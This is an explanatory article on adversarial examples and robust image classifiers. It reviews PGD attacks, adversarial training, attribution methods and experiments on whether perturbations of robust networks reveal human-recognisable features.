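# Do adversarial examples reveal interpretable features of robust neural networks?

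## Adversarial examples, robust networks and explanations of predictions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a neural network gives a different answer. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, an image classifier, a network that names what a picture shows, might label a photo of a horse correctly but give it a different label after a change to the pixels that most people would not notice. Much of the research treats adversarial examples as a security problem, but they also provide evidence about what a network has learned, because a change that flips the answer must have altered something the answer depends on.

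The change that makes an input adversarial usually looks like noise for ordinary classifiers, but often resembles part of another object for classifiers trained to withstand such attacks. Several researchers have taken this as a sign that adversarial examples reveal the network's features, which are patterns in the input that the network responds to and uses. Judging that idea requires understanding how large a change may be, how people find one, what training against attacks achieves, and what it means to explain a prediction.

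### How large a change may be

A classifier gives every image a list of scores, one for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write the image as a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the score of class $c$ as $S_c(x)$. A perturbation $\delta$ is a change added to $x$, and $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_c S_c(x+\delta) \neq \arg\max_c S_c(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon .$$

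Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures the perturbation's size. Most papers use one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, illustrates what these rules allow. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d$ = 3,072. Image files usually store each value as one of 256 levels, which is why $\ell_\infty$ budgets are given in 255ths. The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets every value change at once by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A common $\ell_2$ budget on the same images is 0.5, which is enough to change every value by 2.3 levels or a single value by half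 its range. An attacker can therefore add a faint haze to the whole picture under either budget, but can add a bright dot only under $\ell_2$, where a brighter dot leaves less of the budget for haze.

Budgets for images of different sizes are not directly comparable. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for the much larger ImageNet collection, has 150,528 values, so an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 spread evenly over them allows each to change by about a third of a level. Judging whether an $\varepsilon$ is large or small therefore requires both the norm and the image size.

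Researchers use both norms to approximate the set of changes that should not affect the answer, but distance in pixel values only roughly matches what people notice.

### Searching for a perturbation

Attacks rely on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how fast some quantity rises as each input value increases. The quantity is usually the loss $L(x,y)$, which is large when the network gives the label $y$ a low probability. Training changes the network's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps them fixed and changes the image to raise it.

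The quickest attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step:

$$x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were linear in the input with gradient $g$, this attack would be the strongest possible within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$. It would change each value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss, raising the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. With 3,072 terms in the sum, the increase can be large even though each pixel barely changes, which partly explains why slight changes work.

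Networks are not straight-line functions, though, and the slope at the original image may be a poor guide a few levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by reading the slope again and again. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard adversarial search. It runs as follows:

1. Pick a random perturbation $\delta^0$ within the budget.
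2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, $x+\delta^t$.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the budget. For $\ell_\infty$ this means clipping each entry of the perturbation to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$; for $\ell_2$ it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length $\varepsilon$ if it has grown longer.
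5. Return to step 2 until the allotted steps run out.

In one line,

$$\delta^{t+1} = \mathrm{proj}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta^t, y))\big).$$

For $\ell_2$ budgets, each step usually follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a budget of eight levels. The steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can change direction along the way.

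This version is untargeted, so it pushes the image away from its correct label and accepts any wrong one. A targeted attack picks a class $t$ beforehand and reduces the loss for that class, replacing $+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\cdot,y))$ with $-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\cdot,t))$. Researchers studying features will often prefer a targeted attack because it shows what input would make the network predict a chosen class, such as "dog".

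Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on its random start by restarting it 100,000 times around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and the team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. But the perturbations lay far apart, at angles close to 90° to one another. This makes it harder to read features off an adversarial example, because one image has many quite different perturbations that raise the loss about equally, and a picture shows only one of them, chosen by the random start.

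### How robust a robust network is

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the source of labelled images, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and training then updates the parameters by one step to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten steps of PGD make each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual. The faster one-step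 attack can't replace PGD when larger perturbations are allowed. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on it overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations it produces and had no resistance to PGD.

Researchers measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack within the budget. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by 20 steps of PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 8/255. Since then RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has standardised the test with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with a very large network and 500 million training samples, most of them synthetic. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a modification that raises the robust accuracy of already robust networks after training.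 *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% with a vision transformer.

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) recorded the highest robust accuracy, 75.28%, for the leaderboard entry that combines *MeanSparse* with a large network. The average over the 98 robust networks in that comparison was 53.44%. Robustness is relative, since an attacker with a budget of eight levels can still turn the top network's right answer into a wrong one on about 18 of every 100 images. Its robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 93.6% compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

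In some of the remaining failures, the attack changed what the image shows, so a changed answer is not a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their own team and the language model GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their network. They classed 727 as invalid, meaning that the attack had destroyed or replaced the visible object. In 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is about 90%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only three people, all of whom worked on the project. Still, a budget of 8/255 is evidently large enough to alter the content of some images.

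### Scoring the pixels

An attack produces a new image. Most methods for explaining a prediction instead produce an attribution, a score for each input value that is meant to say how much it mattered to the output. The simplest is the saliency map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced as a way to highlight the areas of a picture that count towards a given class. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, write it as the size of the gradient of the class score:

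$$A_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A saliency map and the first step of an attack use nearly the same raw material. For the standard (cross-entropy) loss, with $p_k$ for the probability that the network gives to class $k$,

$$\nabla_x L(x,y) = -\nabla_x S_y(x) + \sum_k p_k(x)\,\nabla_x S_k(x),$$

so the attack's gradient combines the same score gradients from which saliency maps come. PGD goes on to take further readings at new places. A saliency map stops after one, at the original image.

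The gradient at a single input can miss much of what the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat, and real networks have flat regions like this too. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map assigns the input zero importance, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0.

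Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, to the real one:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da ,$$

where $F$ is the network's output for the class in question. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 1/2, the distance is 2, and the input receives a score of 1, which is right. In general the scores add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing them takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

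The requirement that attributions add up correctly does not determine how much credit each input gets. With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero, because the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, however much the network relies on that pixel being black. Methods can also disagree, as they do on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, which is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, assigns half to each. Both attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues, who make this comparison, call a preference for either "somewhat subjective".

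On real networks, attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap means little unless its maker states them.

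### Recognisable and faithful

An image or map is recognisable if people can see a meaningful pattern in it, whereas an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the network's output depends on. Discussions of robust networks often conflate the two.

Suppose someone traces the outline of a dog from a photograph and presents the drawing as the reason a network answered "dog". The drawing is recognisable, but it does not explain the network's answer, because it would be the same for every network, including one that identifies dogs by the lawn behind them.

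The opposite case is just as easy to construct. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analyse an artificial task with the labels +1 and −1. One input agrees with the label fairly often, and $d$ others carry only a trace of it: each equals $\eta$ times the label, on average, under random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that ignores the stronger input and averages the weak ones is right more than 99% of the time once $\eta \ge 3/\sqrt{d}$, which for $d$ = 3,072 is about 0.05. Its gradient is $1/d$ for every weak input. Drawn as a picture, that is an even grey, and it is a completely faithful account of a very accurate classifier. (Shifting each weak input by $2\eta$ against the label makes the classifier wrong almost every time, which is why Tsipras and colleagues call such inputs non-robust features.)

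Faithfulness is hard to test on a real network because nobody knows the correct attribution. One common check removes the highest-scoring pixels and measures how far the class score falls, but Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score may fall merely because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels. Another check measures how much of the attribution falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. In one example from their paper, a butterfly on a leaf, some of the attribution fell on the leaf, which the network may well have been using. When a map looks wrong, either the map or the network may be at fault, and inspecting the map cannot show which.

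An adversarial example has the advantage of being an input, so anyone can run the network on it and confirm that the perturbation as a whole changes the output. This test doesn't show which part of the perturbation caused the change, or whether the network relies on the same pattern when it labels ordinary photographs.

Tsipras and colleagues observed that the loss gradients of robust networks match what people see in the image far better than those of standard networks do. They argued that people ignore small changes to pixels, so a network trained to ignore them too should come to depend on what people depend on. This is plausible, but the underlying observation was made by visual inspection and establishes only that the gradients are recognisable.

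The idea that adversarial examples reveal the features of robust networks therefore needs at least two kinds of evidence. The first is evidence that people recognize something in the perturbations, which requires viewers who have not been told what to expect. The second is evidence that the network uses what those people see, which is best tested in cases where the experimenter already knows what the network relies on.

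A gradient and a search give the same result for a linear function, because its slope is the same everywhere, but they may differ for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues found early on that some successful perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and that the overall correlation with that gradient weakened as the perturbations grew. If the two methods also differ in robust networks, a saliency map and an adversarial example can provide different explanations of the same prediction, and evidence that one is faithful would not carry over to the other.

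## Large perturbations that turn one class into another

The idea that adversarial examples reveal a network's features rests largely on images that Tsipras and colleagues published in 2018. Other researchers had already seen hints of the effect on handwritten digits, but Tsipras and colleagues produced it on photographs and compared robust networks with standard ones.

They used three image datasets: MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet (part of ImageNet regrouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and insect). On each dataset they trained a standard network and two kinds of robust network, one against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and one against $\ell_2$ attacks. For Restricted ImageNet they used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design that many later experiments also use. They then ran untargeted PGD from test images, so they did not choose which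 class would appear.

In all but one case, the pictures had a larger budget than the training did:

| Images | Norm | Training budget | Picture budget | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| MNIST | $\ell_2$ | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 0.314 | 4.7 | 15 |
| Restricted ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.005 | 0.25 | 50 |
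| Restricted ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 1 | 40 | 40 |

In a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, an $\ell_2$ budget of 40 can change every pixel value by 26 levels out of 255, while the training budget of 1 allows a change of less than one level. Tsipras and colleagues chose the large budgets to make the changes visible, and they acknowledged that perturbations of this size can change what an image shows.

Photographs perturbed to fool standard networks looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those perturbed to fool robust networks took on traits of another class, and many could pass for members of it. The perturbations had the same size limit for every network, so size alone can't explain the difference.

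Tsipras and colleagues also blended each original $x$ with its perturbed version $x'$, as $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda x'$, and raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. For robust networks, one class appeared to change smoothly into the other. The same pixel-by-pixel averaging of two unrelated photographs would look like a double exposure. The blend probably looked smooth because the perturbed image kept the original's pose and layout as it gained features of the new class.

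### Why robust training drops weak features

The artificial task from the same paper, with one strong input and $d$ weak ones, may explain what changes in training. Suppose the strong input, which is always +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. Let $d$ = 10,000, and let each weak input equal $\eta$ = 0.03 times the label on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak input is right only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

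An attacker who can shift every input by $2\eta = 0.06$ can make that average give the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time. The same shift moves the strong input from 1 to 0.94 at worst, so its sign still gives the right answer 95% of the time.

Combining many weak inputs protects a classifier against noise because independent errors partly cancel, but it doesn't protect against an attack, whose shifts all push the output in the same direction.

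The effect on training follows from the loss. Take a linear classifier with weights $w$, which answers with the sign of $w^\top x$, and a loss that falls to zero once the classifier is right by a margin of 1. Because the classifier is linear, the worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation lowers the margin $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises

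$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \varepsilon\|w\|_1)\big],$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. A weak input with a positive weight $w_i$ contributes $w_i(\varepsilon - y x_i)$ to the expression inside the maximum. On average this is $w_i(\varepsilon-\eta)$, or $+0.03\,w_i$ with the numbers above, so the weight raises the loss. It also adds noise, which can only raise the average of a convex function such as this one. Setting the weight to zero removes both costs. The strong input agrees with the label by 0.9 on average (0.95 − 0.05) and contributes $-0.84\,w_1$, so it is worth keeping. In this task, robust training keeps an input only if its average agreement with the label exceeds $\varepsilon$.

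Tsipras and colleagues found the same threshold in a linear classifier that separates handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlate with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Standard training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

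In the artificial task, a classifier that ignores the weak inputs necessarily loses accuracy on unaltered examples. The strong input contradicts the weak ones on 5% of these examples. A classifier with 99% accuracy can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so it must usually follow the weak inputs when they conflict with the strong one. The attack creates the same conflict on 95% of examples, but there the weak inputs indicate the wrong class. The classifier's robust accuracy therefore can't exceed a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

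Real photographs may not impose this price. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance between images with different labels. Even the closest pair in the CIFAR-10 training set lies 0.212 apart, almost seven times the usual budget of 8/255. They proved that when classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier gets every image right under any perturbation up to $r$. Their example measures the distance from an image to each class and answers with the nearest. (The distances also show why nobody could train at the picture budgets. At 0.125, the regions around the closest CIFAR-10 images overlap, and some inputs would need two labels.)

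This proof weakens the link from robustness to human-like features, because a classifier that only compares distances is robust without containing anything that corresponds to an ear or a wing. If it used $\ell_2$ distance, a search for an adversarial example would tend to gradually blend in a nearby picture of another class, which viewers might well recognise. The artificial task explains why robust networks ignore faint patterns, but it contains nothing that people could recognise, so it cannot explain why the remaining patterns should look like parts of animals.

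### Making images with a robust network

In 2019 the same group published two papers that went further with the pictures. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, studied the representation $R(x)$, the list of activations in the last layer before the class scores. They trained ResNet-50 networks with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3, then took a source image $x_1$ and a target image $x_2$ and searched for

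$$\min_\delta \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2 .$$

With a standard network, the search matched the target's representation while the image still looked like the source, whereas with a robust network the image came to look like the target, even when the target's class was absent from training. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the perturbation, the image's representation in the robust network stayed well away from the target's until the limit was far above 3.

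They also increased one component of the representation at a time, starting from random photographs or noise. In robust networks, increasing a given component produced the same kind of pattern in different starting images. Increasing a single component was enough to add stripes or red limbs to a photograph.

The method used no rule to make the images look natural. People who visualise the features of standard networks usually add such a rule, and then can't tell which details came from the network and which came from the rule. Without one, the new detail could come only from the network and the starting image, so the network must contain information about the pattern. Engstrom and colleagues also showed that the patterns appeared in the unaltered test photographs that most activated the same components. This is better evidence than the synthetic images alone because it concerns the network's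 response to ordinary inputs, but they again judged the match by eye.

The searches had an $\ell_2$ budget of 1,000, but two images of 224 × 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart. The budget therefore imposed no limit, so the resulting pictures are adversarial examples only in a very loose sense.

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered images to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class. With one classifier per dataset, they generated new images, filled in missing regions, turned horses into zebras and sharpened low-resolution photographs. Although their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, they could use it to produce recognisable images of many of the 1,000 classes.

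To generate an image, they drew a blurry starting picture from a normal distribution fitted to the chosen class, then ran 60 steps of PGD towards that class with an $\ell_2$ budget of 40. The starting picture already carried the typical colours and rough layout of the class, so not all of the resemblance came from the classifier. (Searches that start from plain noise avoid this problem.)

Automatic measures of image quality gave conflicting results. On ImageNet, the method had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. This score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, the method scored 36.0 and BigGAN 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues gave a plausible reason for the discrepancy: their images are essentially adversarial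 examples, which often fool other classifiers too, so a score based on another classifier's confidence will overstate their quality. The same problem would affect any attempt to use a second network to prove that a perturbation looks like a dog.

Robust classifiers remain useful for generating images. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that they guide diffusion models, which form images by removing noise step by step, to better results than standard classifiers do. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its guiding classifier adversarially for the same reason. Nobody has settled why adversarial training helps. *MAGIC* (2022) describes two rival explanations, that it teaches networks higher-level features or that it keeps their gradients close to the set of natural images. If the second is right, a perturbation could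 look natural without showing much about what determines the network's answers.

### Do robust networks rely on shape?

Another way to learn what a network uses is to remove something from real photographs and see whether its accuracy falls. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) did this to test whether robust networks depend more on object shape and less on texture. They repainted photographs in the style of random paintings, which disturbs texture but keeps outlines, and pushed pixel values towards 0 or 1 until the pictures were nearly binary. Robust networks are usually less accurate even on unaltered photographs, so Zhang and Zhu used as a control an ordinary network whose training they stopped early to bring its accuracy down to a similar level.

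The table below shows the results for Caltech-256, an image dataset with 257 object categories. The last two columns cover only images that the network labelled correctly before the change.

| Network | Unaltered | Repainted | Nearly binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 20.0% |
| Undertrained | 69.0% | 9.8% | 23.1% |
| Robust ($\ell_\infty$, 8/255) | 66.4% | 19.8% | 51.9% |

The robust network's advantage on repainted images is slight here, but on Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller photographs, it scored 18.8% and the standard network 7.3%. Zhang and Zhu also cut images into squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps much of the texture. In most of these tests, the robust networks lost more accuracy than the standard ones.

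Later work mostly used images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, counted only the images that a network assigned to either the shape's class or the texture's class. Robust networks chose the shape about 67% of the time and standard networks about 25%. Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, found the same shift toward shape for both norms and for transformers, a different network design. In their scoring, adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's shape score from 17% to about 44%, while people scored 78%.

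Robust networks became less like people in other respects. When Gavrikov and colleagues changed the contrast of photographs, people scored 66%, the standard ResNet-50 84% and its $\ell_2$-robust counterpart only 32%. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) reversed the colours of ImageNet photographs. Accuracy fell from 76% to 32% for a standard ResNet-50 and from 72% to 23% for a robust one. A network that relied mainly on outlines should have done better.

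The contrast between texture and shape may be too simple. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflicting-cue images spread texture over the background as well as the object, and that the texture often includes pieces of outline. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they broke up local shapes by shuffling small squares of the image. On this evidence, standard networks already depend on the shapes of an object's parts.

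This criticism applies less to Zhang and Zhu's tests because they also removed cues one at a time. In another test, they kept only the low frequencies of an image, which carry its broad, smooth structure, and a robust network scored 71% while the standard one scored 16%. When they kept only the high frequencies, which carry fine detail, the robust network scored 4% and the standard one 17%. Robust networks clearly rely on coarser patterns, and that may be a better description than "shape", since coarse patterns include patches of colour as well as object outlines. Chen and colleagues also found that individual neurons in robust networks often respond to simpler things than those in standard networks do, such as colours and textures instead of whole objects.

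### What the pictures can support

The 2018 experiment has three obvious weaknesses, and later work fixed only one of them. The printed pictures were hand-picked, so they don't show how often the effect fails. Santurkar and colleagues used randomly selected test images throughout and printed failures too.

Most of the pictures still use a much larger perturbation budget than adversarial training did, so they lie far outside the region around ordinary images where training shapes the network's behaviour. They show which patterns raise a class score at that distance, but the network may use other patterns to label an ordinary photograph. In the one case with equal budgets, MNIST under $\ell_\infty$, the robust network still labels about 90% of the attacked digits correctly, so most of those perturbations don't change its answer. Somewhat reassuringly, Engstrom and colleagues could see traits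 of the target image even under tight limits, when the search could not match the target's representation well.

Finally, the researchers judged the resemblance themselves, knowing what they hoped to see. Controlled tests with human subjects came later. In their 2020 review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues still considered it unconfirmed that robust networks are easier for people to understand, though they noted that much research already relied on this claim. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) similarly complains that researchers have seldom calibrated claims that perturbations carry meaning against positive and negative controls. For these pictures, a simple negative control could be to ask viewers to find a dog in perturbations aimed at another class.

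One of the failures that Santurkar and colleagues printed may be better evidence about faithfulness than the successes are. They trained an $\ell_\infty$-robust classifier to tell horses from zebras and ran the search from zebra photographs towards "horse". The zebras did not become convincing horses. The classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, presumably because the sky helped to separate the two sets of training photographs. If so, the search had exposed an unintended shortcut. They could easily have checked this by replacing the sky in ordinary photographs and seeing whether the label changed, but they reported no such test.

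## Perturbations of ordinary networks that carry features people cannot see

Perturbations that fool an ordinary network usually look like noise, but they may contain patterns that help distinguish one class from another. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by building a training set in which only the perturbations helped predict the labels. If a new network could learn from that set to recognise ordinary photographs, the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs.

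### What counts as a non-robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature more broadly than as a pattern that a network uses. For them it is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0 .$$

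It is robust if it still agrees after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0 .$$

A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The strong one averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The faint one averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of either number matches the label about 84% of the time, and each has a correlation of 0.71 with the label. But an attacker who can shift either number by 0.2 lowers the strong one's score to 0.57 and the faint one's to −0.71. The faint number is a non-robust feature, but in ordinary training it is as useful as the strong one for predicting the label.

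*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that the definition of a non-robust feature includes some features whose predictive part is entirely robust. If a robust, useful feature is mixed with a useless but very sensitive one, a small perturbation may reverse the mixture, which then counts as non-robust.

### Training on labels that look wrong

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues built the training set as follows:

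1. Train a standard ResNet-50.
2. Pick a target class for each training image. In one version of the set the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Run 100 steps of targeted PGD with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, so that the network gives the image its target class.
4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

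To a person, nearly every image in the shifted set clearly shows one thing but is labeled as another. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
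| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on a newly collected test set, so the result isn't specific to the original test set.

The shifted set is the stricter test because the animals people see in it consistently indicate the wrong label. A network that had learned from those animals would call a test photograph of a cat a deer. When Ilyas and colleagues shifted the test labels in the same way, the network matched only 16.2% of them, so it had relied more on the perturbations than on the animals. This result also addresses Goh's impostors, which mix a predictive part with a useless one. An attack on such a mixture would mainly change the useless part and leave the predictive part attached to the wrong label, so the new network would fail on ordinary photographs.

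As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the shifted set with a robust network. The new network scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned from the visible animals. A budget of 0.5 rarely changes a robust network's answer, so the perturbations contained little of the target class. Perturbations of robust networks can still contain features of the target class, but the pictures of one class turning into another needed much larger budgets.

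Ilyas and colleagues concluded that standard networks rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. This may also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because separately trained networks learn the same predictive patterns. In support of this, they found that among five network designs trained on the shifted set, those that scored higher on normal photographs were also fooled more often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

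### Keeping only what a robust network uses

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training image $x$, they started from another image, chosen at random, and altered it over 1,000 steps to bring a robust network's representation of it as close as possible to that of $x$. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues used the same kind of search to make one photograph look like another. Ilyas and colleagues then saved the altered image with the label of $x$. Because the starting image was random, its content doesn't predict the label, so whatever does should come from features that the robust network uses. They built a non-robust set in the same way with a standard network, and each image in that set still looks mostly like its random starting image.

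| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_2$ budget 0.25 | $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the data were changed, so the data play some role in vulnerability. But this network is much less robust than the one that supplied its features, and the gap widens under harder tests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robust set and measured 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, so the term "robust feature" overstates the robustness of what this procedure extracts.

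### Objections to the relabelling experiment

The online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019, along with replies.

One concern was that visible features had leaked into the perturbations. In the random-target set, a visible feature such as a blue background is initially unrelated to the assigned labels. The attack pushes it slightly towards the target in every image, and a new network could learn from that consistent push. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model that used only these features scored 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random-target set. After training on the shifted set, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. Leakage may therefore explain a fair part of the 63.3% in the table for the random-target set, and more capable features than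 Goh's linear ones might explain more. He found no sign that leakage contributed to the 43.7% for the shifted set.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, labelled with its wrong predictions. A new network trained on these images scored 49.7% on correctly labelled photographs. Wallace argued that the labels leak information about the first network, so the new network partly copies it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this copying happens but did not accept it as a criticism. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, the second network learns a real association from the mistake.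 They argued that copying works only if the copied features are useful, which was their original claim.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, produced perturbations that change a network's answer and teach a new network almost nothing. He trained ten extra networks $f_i$ and changed the search so that each step followed

$$-\Big(\nabla_x L(f,x,t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\nabla_x L(f_i,x,y)\big]\Big).$$

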